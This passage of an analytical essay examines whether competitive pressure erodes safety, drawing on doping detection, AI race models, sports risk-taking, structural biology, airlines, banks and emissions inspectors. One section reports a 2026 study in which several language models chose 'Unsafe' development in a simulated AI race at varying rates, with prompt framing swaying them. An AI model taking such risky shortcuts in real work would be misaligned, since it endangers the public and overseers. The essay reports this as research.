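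The share of dopers who are ever caught may be higher than one in 19. The survey covered a year and the tests only one event, so some athletes had probably stopped doping in time to pass. Officials also test many athletes repeatedly. Ten independent tests that each had a 2% chance of catching a doper would together have an 18% chance. Repetition helps much less if the laboratory can't recognise the drug.

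Anti-doping officials have tried to make detection depend less on finding a drug on the day of a test. The athlete biological passport records markers in an athlete's blood over time, so that officials can investigate changes that training or illness doesn't explain. Laboratories also keep samples for years and test them again with better methods. Retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Olympics caught more than 100 athletes who had originally escaped detection. An athlete who dopes today must therefore consider what laboratories will be able to find years from now. Rules requiring AI developers to keep their test records would create a similar risk, though a penalty long after the race may worry a struggling company very little.

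The surveys fit the view that people cheat when they expect to get away with it, but they can't show that better detection would reduce cheating. That would require comparing different levels of detection. *Doping Prevalence among U.S. Elite Athletes Subject to Drug Testing* found that doping was no more common in sports that the US Anti-Doping Agency considers high-risk. Athletes in those sports typically face the most testing, which may have offset the greater temptation. The agency's categories also may not measure temptation well.

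Basketball offers a better comparison. *Crime on the Court* (1984), by the economists McCormick and Tollison, studied an American college league that had increased its referees from two to three per game. The number of fouls called fell by 34%, even though a third referee should notice more fouls, which suggests that players committed far fewer. Other economists published a correction in 2007, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. Enforcement is also unusually easy in basketball, because referees see the offence happen and penalise it within seconds.

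Enforcement may not eliminate cheating even where it works. Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2016) explain that some economists treat doping control as an inspection game. Athletes want to dope without being caught, and testers want to catch dopers without wasting tests on clean athletes. Testing would waste money if everyone were clean, but athletes would dope if nobody tested, so the predicted result is some doping and some testing. A regulator that cuts inspections after a few years of finding little cheating may therefore bring the cheating back.

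### Detection in an AI race

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) adds the chance of being caught to a model of AI development. Two developers earn income from intermediate products over a series of rounds, and whoever finishes first wins a large prize. Unsafe developers avoid the cost of safety and move faster than safe ones, but a disaster may wipe out everything they have earned. If others find out that a developer is unsafe, nobody uses its products in that round and it earns nothing.

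The developers tend to copy whichever strategy has earned more rather than calculate their best move, and Han and colleagues work out which strategy spreads. When the race is short and the prize is large, that depends only on the speed advantage, s, and the probability of disaster, r, of a developer that always ignores safety.

If every developer is unsafe, each reaches the prize s times as fast but keeps it only with probability 1 − r. Safety is therefore better for the developers as a group when (1 − r) × s is less than 1. However, safety spreads through copying only at a higher level of danger. If a developer is equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival, being unsafe wins it three quarters of the prize on average, because it beats the safe rival and shares the prize with the unsafe one. Being safe wins it one quarter on average. An unsafe developer therefore wins three times as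 much, s times as fast, so safety spreads only if (1 − r) × 3s is less than 1.

If unsafe developers are 50% faster, these conditions give three zones:

- When the danger is below 33%, developers ignore safety and are better off as a group for doing so.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe development spreads.
- Above 78%, safe development spreads without any regulation.

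Detection makes almost no difference in the short race. In one case that Han and colleagues examine, the prize is 10,000, the race takes a safe developer 100 rounds, and the income available in each round is 4. An unsafe developer that is caught loses a few units of income but keeps its progress and can still win the prize. Losing its income in every later round as well would not change the result. This matches the earlier finding that a fine has little effect when the inspector can't take away the prize.

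An unsafe developer in this example needs about 67 rounds to finish. If detection meant disqualification, a 10% chance of being caught in each round would leave it less than one chance in a thousand of finishing. The model is therefore weak evidence against detection as a deterrent in general, but it does suggest that bad publicity during a short race won't stop a developer that expects to win.

The threat of copying an unsafe rival doesn't help in a short race either. Han and colleagues include a developer that starts out safe and then does whatever its rival did in the previous round. By the time it responds, the rival is already ahead and goes on to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, by contrast, the threat of a rival's response can keep both firms slow.

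### When monitoring is too strict

In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the distant prize, so the chance of being caught becomes important. The table uses Han and colleagues' formulas to compare developers that are always safe with developers that never are. It assumes a very long race in which each round brings income of 4, safety costs 1 and unsafe developers are 50% faster.

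| Chance of being found out in each round | Safety is better for the developers as a group if the danger is above | Safe development spreads if the danger is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 64% |
| 25% | 47% | 40% |
| 50% | 33% | 0% |

With no monitoring, developers take too many risks when the danger is between 50% and 64%. With a 50% chance of being caught, they are careful at any level of danger, even though they would earn more as a group by moving quickly when the danger is below 33%. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators should sometimes relax monitoring and encourage risk-taking.

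*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, the follow-up by Han, Pereira and colleagues, looks at how safe developers can affect others in a short race. They can slow down an unsafe rival, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it, or speed up another safe developer by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action slows down the developer that takes it.

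Punishment helps most at intermediate levels of danger, where developers would be better off if all were safe but unsafe development spreads. If safe developers can halt an unsafe rival, safety spreads throughout this range, even if they have to stop their own progress to do it. With a 75% danger and incentives that slow the developer using them by as much as they change the other's speed, unsafe development prevails 34% of the time under punishment and 90% under rewards. Rewards do better than punishment if they are powerful enough. When an incentive slows the developer using it by 1.5 units and changes the other's speed by 3, the figures are 26% under punishment and 16% under rewards.

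When the danger is low, punishment that is easy to impose and powerful holds back fast development that would have left the developers better off. Rewards don't have this drawback. The follow-up therefore recommends rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishment when the danger is clearly high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

This advice is harder to accept for AI. Both papers judge outcomes by developers' earnings, and although the first also considers disasters that hurt rivals, neither counts harm to the public. By this measure, unsafe development is still desirable at up to a one-in-three chance that a developer loses everything. When that chance is 25%, being 50% faster raises a developer's expected earnings by only 12.5%. If a disaster did the public harm worth more than half of what a developer would earn in a safe race, the extra speed would do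 more harm than good. Punishing unsafe developers would then be justified at levels of danger where it is excessive under the model.

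## Do competitors who fall behind take more risks?

Models of racing and cheating disagree about whether a developer that has fallen behind is the most likely to cut corners, though it seems to have the least to lose. In the Armstrong race, the danger is greatest when the teams are level. In contests with inspectors, either the leader or the laggard may have more reason to cheat. Researchers can check these predictions in sport and finance, where competitors make repeated choices while knowing their rank. Two studies from 2026 put people and language models into a simplified AI race.

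### Why a bad gamble can be worth taking

A gamble that lowers a competitor's average result can still raise its chance of winning. For example, an ice hockey coach may replace the goalkeeper with an extra attacker. Suppose there is time for only one more goal, and each team has a 10% chance of scoring it if the goalkeeper stays on the ice. With the extra attacker, the coach's team has a 20% chance, but the opponents are shooting at an empty net and have a 40% chance. The move doubles the team's chance of scoring but lowers its average goal difference by a fifth of a goal.

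But a team already one goal behind loses nothing by conceding another, and the move doubles its chance of a draw, which counts as half a win in the table.

| Position of the coach's team | Expected wins with the goalkeeper | Expected wins with the extra attacker |
|---|---|---|
| One goal ahead | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Level | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| One goal behind | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Three goals behind | 0 | 0 |

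A risky move helps only the team that is one goal behind. In the decision rule for a shortcut, p₁ − p₀ is positive for that team and negative for the leader, even though the move is the same. It neither hurts nor helps a team three goals behind, because one goal wouldn't be enough to avoid a loss.

A losing hockey coach can gamble because a heavy defeat is no worse than a narrow one. A developer in second place is in much the same position if the model it rushes out is merely disappointing, because it may just stay second. But if the model causes a disaster, the developer ends up worse off than if it had accepted second place.

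### Weightlifters, racing drivers and fund managers

Weightlifting provides unusually clear evidence because lifters announce each weight before they attempt it, so researchers can separate the risk an athlete chose from the result. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) covers 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and world and European championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete has three attempts at each of two lifts, and the best successful attempt at each counts. A heavier weight brings a better score but a higher chance of failure.

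Better athletes both rank higher and lift more, so a simple comparison between leaders and laggards would be misleading. Genakos and Pagliero instead compared the same athlete's choices at different ranks within one competition. Ranks changed enough to make this possible, with an athlete's best and worst positions during a competition 6.4 places apart on average.

Athletes chose heavier weights when they were behind than when they were in the lead, and they took the most risk in sixth place. In that position they announced at least 1.8 kg more than when they were first, which is half the usual increase between attempts. The difference shrank further down the ranking and disappeared below 17th place. The announced weight changed most between first and second place and between third and fourth, where an athlete drops out of the medals. This suggests that the athletes were responding to the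 prizes. The effect is small, at little more than 1% of the weight in a typical attempt.

At a given weight, a weightlifter was also at least 10% more likely to complete the lift when ranked sixth than when ranked first, which Genakos and Pagliero attribute to the pressure of leading. Someone who saw only the failed lifts might have concluded that the leaders were taking more risks. *Reference Points, Risk-Taking Behavior, and Competitive Outcomes in Sequential Settings* (2024) found that pressure from rivals led lifters in bench press contests to attempt heavier weights, which supports the broader link between competition and risk.

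Stock-car racing is a closer analogy to safety shortcuts because a reckless driver can hurt other people. In *The Incentive Effects of Tournament Compensation Systems*, Becker and Huselid (1992) found that the gap between prizes affected drivers' performance and safety, with the strongest effects at larger gaps. This suggests that the prize gap matters, but it is little evidence of whether a driver's rank affects risk-taking.

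*Competitive Crowding and Risk Taking in a Tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) estimated each driver's probability of crashing in a race, using results from NASCAR's Winston Cup Series from 1990 to 2003. Drivers crashed more often when lower-ranked rivals were close enough to take their position. These rivals had a larger effect than those just above, and the effect was strongest when the rankings had been stable from race to race. A driver defending a position may therefore take more risks than one trying to gain a place. But a crash is a less direct measure of risk-taking than an announced weight, because pressure or another driver's mistake can also cause one.

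Formula One shows a similar pattern. Collisions between drivers of similar age were especially common when the two had similar status, when they ranked high or when the season was nearly over, according to Greve's summary of a 2018 study by Piezunka, Lee and colleagues.

Fund managers compete for savers' money partly on how their results compare with those of other funds. Genakos and Pagliero cite two studies from the 1990s in which mutual funds with poor results at midyear then made their returns more volatile. A manager who is behind in July can try to catch up by taking bigger risks, and the savers bear much of the loss if the attempt fails. Genakos and Pagliero also cite earlier work in which losing football teams were more likely to make a risky substitution.

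Not every study finds that trailing competitors take more risks. *Leading effect risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments* studied professional teams that started the second stage of a contest from unequal positions and did not find the expected increase in risk-taking by the teams that were behind.

Risk-taking may depend on the relationship between competitors as well as their positions. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) examined play-by-play records from American professional football and found that teams took more risks against traditional rivals than against other opponents. A laboratory experiment in the same study linked rivalry to physical arousal and a stronger focus on potential gains. If company heads react similarly, a bitter rivalry could lead them to take risks that their position alone wouldn't justify.

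People also take risks in contests where gambling is a mistake. In *No guts, no glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) designed tournaments in which the best strategy was to take no risk. In the most competitive version, fewer than 10% of participants followed that strategy in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. Participants took less risk when the experimenters stopped showing them the winners' decisions or reduced the number of contestants. A competitor may therefore imitate a winner's gamble without noticing how many similar gambles failed.

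In the sporting evidence, competitors take the most risk when they are close to a valuable position, whether they are trying to reach it or keep it, rather than when they are at the back of the field. For AI, this suggests that companies within reach of first place are a greater concern than those far behind, and it gives little reason to assume that the current leader will be careful.

### People in a simulated AI race

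In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han reported an experiment based on the model of safe and unsafe developers that Han helped build. They recruited people online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps. Players could see each other's previous choices, earnings and progress.

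From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize. The winner, or both players in a tie, could then suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a 60% maximum, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

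Within each round, Unsafe was always the better choice. It earned 2.4 units against a Safe rival, compared with 1 for Safe, and 2 units against an Unsafe rival, compared with 0.6. It also moved the player further forward, and any penalty came only at the end of the race. Over the whole race, two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect 61 each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%.

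At the two higher levels, both players would gain from staying safe, but a rival could easily exploit a Safe player. With a maximum risk of 90%, a rival who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds would face only a 10% chance of a setback and would win the whole prize instead of sharing it.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main hypotheses before collecting the data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand by a choice among six lotteries, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. The table gives the results for the 338 participants in the main analysis, excluding the first round.

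| Maximum chance of a setback | Participants | Share of choices that were Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

The researchers added the 10% version after people didn't behave as the original model predicted. Participants chose Unsafe more often in that version, and the difference was barely statistically significant. However, the researchers ran it months later with a different mix of people. About 69% were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. Once the analysis allowed for nationality, age, sex and willingness to gamble, the differences between the three versions were no longer significant.

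### The rival's last move and the player's position

Fernández Domingos and Han found no support for their main hypotheses, so they looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. In the simpler versions of their analysis, a rival's Unsafe move more than doubled the odds that a player would respond with Unsafe. A player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after a rival's Safe move would have about a 70% chance after an Unsafe one.

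This resembles a race to the bottom, but the pattern could appear even if neither player's recklessness caused the other's. If Anna is inclined to choose Unsafe throughout and Ben copies her, Ben's last move will predict Anna's next one even if she ignores him. In the type of analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which lets each pair have its own general level of Unsafe play, the estimated effect was less than half as large. Its p-value was 0.057, just short of the conventional standard for significance, which is a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

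The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player who was further ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe. The p-value was 0.048 when the analysis accounted for the player's first choice and 0.113 when it didn't. A result so close to the 0.05 threshold would be modest evidence even for a preregistered hypothesis, and it is weaker when it comes from a search through several possible patterns.

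The direction of the effect also depended on what happened in the previous round. The table shows how the odds of choosing Unsafe changed when a player was one step further ahead, using estimates from the more favourable version.

| Choices in the previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | 26% lower |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 8% lower |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 19% higher |
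| Both Unsafe | 23% higher |

Players who had just chosen Unsafe were more likely to choose it again when ahead than when behind. A single estimate of the effect of position across all four situations suggested that leaders were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, but the researchers couldn't clearly distinguish the effect from zero. The experiment therefore gives no general support to the idea that falling behind makes people take more risks.

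Even a strong effect would have been hard to apply to companies, because a losing player risked almost nothing by being reckless. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, whereas an AI company in second place has no such protection if its model causes a disaster. With a maximum risk of 90%, a player could choose Safe once and then Unsafe in every later round, staying half a step behind a rival who always chose Unsafe. That player could expect about 17 units, compared with 12 for the rival who won.

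The game also left out harm to other people. Players risked only their own winnings of a few pounds, and they had no customers, regulators or staff. Still, the experiment suggests that a common rule might work partly by reassuring each competitor about the other's next move. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend testing this by adding monitoring, binding commitments and agreements to slow down.

### Language models in the same game

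A month later, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam et al., 2026) tested seven language models on the same game, each playing against a copy of itself. Over the first five rounds, the models' share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 chose Unsafe 22% of the time and Claude Opus 5 33%. The human participants averaged 56%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came close at 54%, but its sequences of choices were quite different from most people's.

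Pham and colleagues studied the effect of position in races with three to five players, using the two OpenAI models. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position, unless the researchers described the head of its company as willing or unwilling to take risks. For GPT-5-nano, the direction of the effect depended on this description.

| Description of the company head | Unsafe choices when leading | When in the middle | When last |
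|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 30% | 33% |
| Low willingness to take risks | 6% | 15% | 12% |
| Medium | 41% | 38% | 33% |
| High | 63% | 54% | 50% |

With no description, the model was more reckless when it was behind, as the title of the human experiment would predict. With a risk-loving description, it was more reckless in the lead. Pham and colleagues warn that this reversal may not show how the model responds to leading, because unsafe moves are faster and a player that chooses them often is more likely to be in front. The same problem would affect a comparison of real developers, since skipping tests might be what put a company in the lead.

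The models may also have misunderstood the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it correctly predicted how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated the expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. They didn't run this test on the seven models in the main comparison, so it's unclear how many of those models' choices reflected a sound understanding of the risks.

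These results provide little evidence about how AI companies behave. A language model has no investors or staff, and changing a sentence about its imagined chief executive can shift its choices by more than 50 percentage points. A model's behavior in the game also doesn't show that its developer behaves the same way, whether the model is a cautious Claude or a reckless Gemini. The study is more useful as a warning against predicting behavior from incentives alone, since seven models faced the same prizes and penalties, but some were usually safe and others usually unsafe. If companies one day let AI agents decide when to stop testing, the agents' instructions could affect that decision as much as the company's place in the race.

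### When a country that is behind will gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a serious competitor should gamble on a dangerous technology, which we can't learn from either experiment. In the model, two states race to deploy a new technology, such as an AI weapon. In each period, a state can deploy what it has, wait until it understands the technology better, or deploy a less powerful version that it already understands well. Deploying a more powerful version improves a state's odds of winning, but it also raises the chance of a disaster, which would hurt the rival as well.

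A simplified calculation shows when a state that is behind will gamble. Suppose a disaster counts as a loss of 1, a win as 0 and a rival's win as a loss of e, the enmity between the two states. If the lagging state waits, its rival wins safely and its loss is e. If it deploys now, it has an 11% chance of disaster, a 29% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing to its rival anyway, so its expected loss is 0.11 + 0.6e. Deploying therefore has the lower expected loss when e is above 0.275.

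If the laggard's technology gives it only a 4% chance of winning, the gamble is worthwhile only if enmity is above 0.73. A laggard with no chance of winning should never gamble, because a disaster is worse than losing. The most dangerous laggard is therefore one that hates to lose and is still close enough to win. Stafford and colleagues compare it to a runner who is too far behind to win honestly but not far enough behind to give up. The weightlifters in sixth place were in a similar position.

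Catching up can make such a laggard safer. Once it knows as much as the leader, it can deploy a version that is equally likely to win but much less likely to cause a disaster. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of disaster falls from 11% to 1%. A level race is then safer than an unequal one, the reverse of the Armstrong result. But if enmity is low or the laggard's technology is weak, the laggard waits while it is behind, and the danger rises when it catches up.

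The severity of the trade-off between safety and performance also matters, and making a technology safer can increase the total risk. In another example, enmity is 0.3 and one state starts ahead. If deploying the most powerful version available carries a 25% chance of disaster, neither state will deploy it, and the total chance of disaster over the race is about 4% in the model. If engineers reduce the 25% to 15%, both states deploy their most powerful versions as soon as they can, and the total chance of disaster rises to 16%. Even reducing the risk of each deployment to 6% would leave the total above its original level.

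In Gan's model, companies that sped up in response to better safety research lost up to about a third of the benefit. These states lose more than the entire benefit, because the improvement leads them to deploy a version they otherwise wouldn't have. But if enmity is so high that the states would deploy their most powerful versions anyway, making those versions safer reduces the danger.

The main findings hold when Stafford and colleagues add more competitors or confine the harm to the state that caused it, so they may apply to companies too. But their model covers only the safest stable outcome, and real competitors may settle on a less safe one. It also assumes that each side knows how much the other knows, which is only partly true of AI companies.

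### What would settle the question for AI developers

A convincing study would compare each developer with itself at different positions in the race, as Genakos and Pagliero did with weightlifters. The order at the top changes often enough to make this possible. Researchers would need to know how much testing a company had planned for a model before a rival moved ahead, and how much it then did. If the company dropped tests or brought its release forward soon after a rival's unexpected launch, that would be good evidence that falling behind had influenced its decision, because its own shortcuts couldn't have caused the rival's launch.

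The same records could show whether a leader cuts testing when a rival is about to overtake it, as the stock-car results would suggest. Embedded evaluators could collect this information if their agreements let them see test plans as well as finished models. They would also need to record delays and extra tests, since counting only shortcuts would miss cases where a company that had fallen behind became more careful.

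The small number of frontier developers is a harder problem to solve. Genakos and Pagliero needed about 28,000 attempts to measure a difference of little more than 1% in the weights athletes chose. With only a handful of companies releasing a few major models a year, researchers could detect only a large effect.

Researchers could run experiments that give some players a head start at random, so that a player's own recklessness no longer determines who is ahead. They could also let setbacks affect losers as well as winners, and make an Unsafe choice reduce the earnings of people outside the race. If players who started behind still chose Unsafe more often under those rules, the case that falling behind causes recklessness would be much stronger.

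## Does competition lower safety in other industries?

Economists have tested whether competitive pressure makes people less careful by studying industries with thousands of competitors and decades of records, which frontier AI development lacks. It often does, but American airlines had fewer fatal accidents after the government opened the industry to more competition, and economists still disagree about banks.

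### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biology is one of the closest parallels to an AI race, with laboratories competing to be first to publish the shape of a protein. A biologist grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and fits a model of the protein's atoms to the resulting pattern. Spending longer on the crystals and the model makes the result more accurate but gives another team time to publish first.

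Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied 20,434 proteins using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where scientists deposit the structures they have worked out. They measured speed by the time between the X-ray experiment and the deposit. Their quality index combines how detailed the data are, how well the structure fits the data, and how often the structure contains unlikely angles between atoms. The archive calculates or checks these measures, so scientists can't exaggerate them. They counted a protein as the subject of a race if a second team had deposited its own structure before the archive released the first team's.

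Important proteins attract more rivals. Hill and Stein predicted how often other scientists would cite each protein structure, using only facts known in advance, such as the species and the number of earlier papers about the protein. Proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations were about 60% more likely to be in a race than those at the 10th. Laboratories finished the important structures faster but at lower quality, and the drop in quality also appeared in comparisons of projects by the same lead scientist.

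Important proteins might be harder to work out, so Hill and Stein used structural genomics groups as a comparison. These are publicly funded teams that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other laboratories, so they have less reason to hurry to be first. The table shows how speed and quality change between the less important and the more important proteins.

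| | University and company laboratories | Structural genomics groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time from X-ray data to deposit | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer |
| Quality index, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower |

If difficulty affects both groups equally, competition accounts for the gap between them of just over four months and 0.39 standard deviations. A fall of 0.39 standard deviations would move a structure from the median of a normal distribution to about the 35th percentile.

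A more direct comparison gives weaker results. When a protein actually ended in a race, laboratories finished it sooner than other proteins, but the quality was almost the same. Hill and Stein reply that an actual race is a poor measure of what scientists feared while they were working, since a team may hurry because it fears a rival that doesn't exist. This is plausible, but it means their main estimate depends on the two groups being comparable.

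They also ran an experiment in which 309 structural biologists imagined a project. Those who read that another team was probably doing similar work said they would finish in 11 months, while those who read that nobody else was said 17. The group facing competition also planned slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments, scoring 3.4% lower on an index of care. Only about a tenth of the scientists contacted gave complete answers, and people may not like to admit that they would skip a check.

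The losers of these races kept much of the reward. In an earlier paper, *Scooped!* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to a result were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although the winners received more attention. Even a moderate prize gap seems to make scientists hurry. Other teams later recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the whole experiment, at a typical cost of $120,000. Hill and Stein put the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. A poor protein structure can be replaced, but it may not be possible to undo the damage done by a dangerous AI model.

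### Airlines with little money

An airline that is short of money may save on maintenance or training, and it has less to lose if an accident puts it out of business. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) examined the records of 35 large passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Lower profits were associated with more accidents and other safety incidents, particularly at the smaller airlines. This is a correlation, and bad management could cause both low profits and accidents. Rose also measured profits rather than competition, and airlines can be unprofitable for other reasons.

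The deregulation of US airlines gives more direct evidence about competition. In 1978 the government began to remove its controls on fares and routes, and airlines had to compete much harder for passengers. According to a 1991 article from the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, fatal accidents averaged 6.3 a year before deregulation and 3.8 a year after it. Aircraft and air traffic control were also improving, so competition may not have caused the decline, but any harm it did was too small to reverse the improvement. The article's author and another economist, William Shughart, also looked for a harmful effect in deaths per mile flown and found none.

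These results are compatible. The government stopped regulating fares but kept regulating safety, which limited how far a struggling airline could cut costs. Drug companies face a similar limit because they can't sell a medicine until a regulator approves it. Airlines also have their own reason to prevent crashes, which are highly visible and kill their customers. Under these conditions, competition can reduce profits without making flying much more dangerous, even if the poorest airlines remain somewhat riskier than the rest.

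### Why economists disagree about banks

In 1990 the economist Michael Keeley argued that competition leads banks to take more risks because it reduces what they lose by failing. Suppose a risky investment would add 5 to a bank's expected profit this year but bring a 10% chance of failure. A bank whose future profits are worth 80 would lose 8 on average, so it declines. If competition halves its future profits to 40, the average loss is only 4 and the investment becomes worthwhile. Keeley found that large American banks with more market power held more capital and were less likely to default, as this argument predicts.

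Boyd and de Nicoló (2005), in *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited*, pointed out that competition can also make banks safer. Keeley's argument relies mainly on competition for deposits, which forces banks to pay savers more. Banks also compete to lend, which lowers the interest borrowers pay and makes those borrowers less inclined to take risks.

For example, a business borrows 100 from a bank and can choose between two projects. The safe one always returns 120. The risky one has a 60% chance of returning 130 and otherwise returns nothing, in which case the business defaults and the bank bears the loss.

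| Interest on the loan | Business's expected profit from the safe project | Business's expected profit from the risky project |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 16.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 12 |

At the higher rate, the business prefers the risky project because the business pays the interest only if the project succeeds. A bank with little competition can therefore end up with riskier loans, even if it chooses its customers carefully. Competition makes banks safer overall only if this effect outweighs the one Keeley described.

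Boyd and De Nicolò called the evidence "mixed". In a later draft paper, *Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (2006), Boyd, De Nicolò and Jalal blamed this partly on the data, since most studies had a good measure of either risk or competition but not both. Their *Bank Competition, Risk, and Asset Allocations* (2007) examined about 2,500 American banks and about 2,600 banks in 134 non-industrialised countries. In both samples, banks that faced more competition were less likely to fail. But the comparison is observational, so countries or towns with more competitive banks may differ in other ways that affect bank failure.

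Competition can also make banks more careful and still more likely to fail. In the model from *Competition and Risk Taking in Banking*, competition cuts profit margins and brings banks closer to failure, so they choose safer loans. The safer loans don't make up for the thinner margins, and the banking system becomes less stable. A researcher who looked only at the banks' choice of loans would wrongly conclude that competition had made them safer.

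### Car inspectors who need customers

In New York, private garages test whether cars meet pollution standards. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail. Most drivers want to pass, and the extra pollution harms other people. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that drivers who failed a test were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year. A garage can earn far more from a regular customer's repairs than from the test fee.

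Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010. They compared garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, adjusting for factors such as each car's make, model, age and mileage. Each additional rival raised the chance of passing by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points. Since only 7% of cars failed, one more rival let through about one in every hundred cars that would otherwise have failed.

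The table shows where the effect was strongest.

| Cars or garages | Change in the pass rate for each additional rival, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Cars built before 2001 | 0.25 |
| Cars built in 2001 or later | 0.00 |
| Garages open for more than a year | 0.07 |
| Garages in their first year | 0.29 |

Three comparisons make it more likely that cheating explains the result. The rules for cars built before 2001 made it easier for a mechanic to erase a fault from the car's computer just before a test, and only those cars passed more often when a garage had more rivals. New garages, which needed to attract customers, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't pass more of them when other garages were nearby. Bennett and colleagues still warn that they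 can't be certain competition caused the higher pass rates, because garages choose where to open.

*Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) found a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may test cars in each area and added competitors in 13 areas between 2013 and 2024. The study used more than 15 million inspections of older cars to follow the same cars and firms before and after a new rival arrived. The pass rate for pollution tests at existing stations rose by about 5 percentage points from 90%, so the stations rejected about half as many cars. Pass rates started to rise at least six months before the new rival opened, perhaps because stations were building a reputation for leniency.

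The increase was largest where a monopoly got its first rival, and further rivals made less difference. Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most garages already had competitors nearby. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, which has many competing stations, they found almost no effect either, although suspiciously many test readings fell just below the legal limit. If AI companies behave the same way, a fourth leading developer might add little harm, because competition among the first three would already have caused most of it.

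In the Chilean researchers' model, two competing stations have a strong reason to copy each other. If one becomes lenient, an honest rival loses customers until it becomes lenient too. Both then have the same share of customers as before but risk losing their licences, so they would be better off if both stayed honest. The threat of losing a licence wasn't enough to keep them honest. This is a race to the bottom, unlike the contest between two teams discussed earlier, where one team's cheating made cheating less attractive to the other.

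Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% in areas where a new competitor arrived. The government usually added stations because the number of vehicles was growing, so heavier traffic may explain some of the increase. Road accidents did not rise measurably, although stations also became more lenient in checking brakes and other safety equipment. Barahona and colleagues suggest that drivers learned about faults in this equipment anyway and repaired them or drove more carefully. Drivers have much less reason to repair a fault that harms only other people.

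Barahona and colleagues propose giving each area to a single testing firm. Where that isn't possible, the government could assign each driver to a station and make switching costly, so leniency would no longer attract customers.

### Auditors paid by the factories they inspect

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar idea on pollution auditors. Highly polluting factories there had to submit a yearly report by an outside auditor, whom they chose and paid. An auditor caught cheating could lose the right to audit, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. Even so, some auditors were probably making up their results, since some audits sold for $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

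Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change this system for two years. They randomly put half of 473 factories under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee that covered the cost of proper measurements.
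- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their results matched the engineers'.

Under the old rules, 29% of audits falsely reported that a factory's pollution was within the limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new rules cut these false reports by 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more honest under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring better people. The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest ones improved most, and they had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters.

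This is better evidence of cause and effect than the garage studies because the experiment assigned factories to the new rules at random. But it didn't change how much the factories competed. It also tested all the reforms together, so it can't show whether assigning auditors to factories would have worked without the surprise checks, or vice versa.

### Passing the test without meeting the standard

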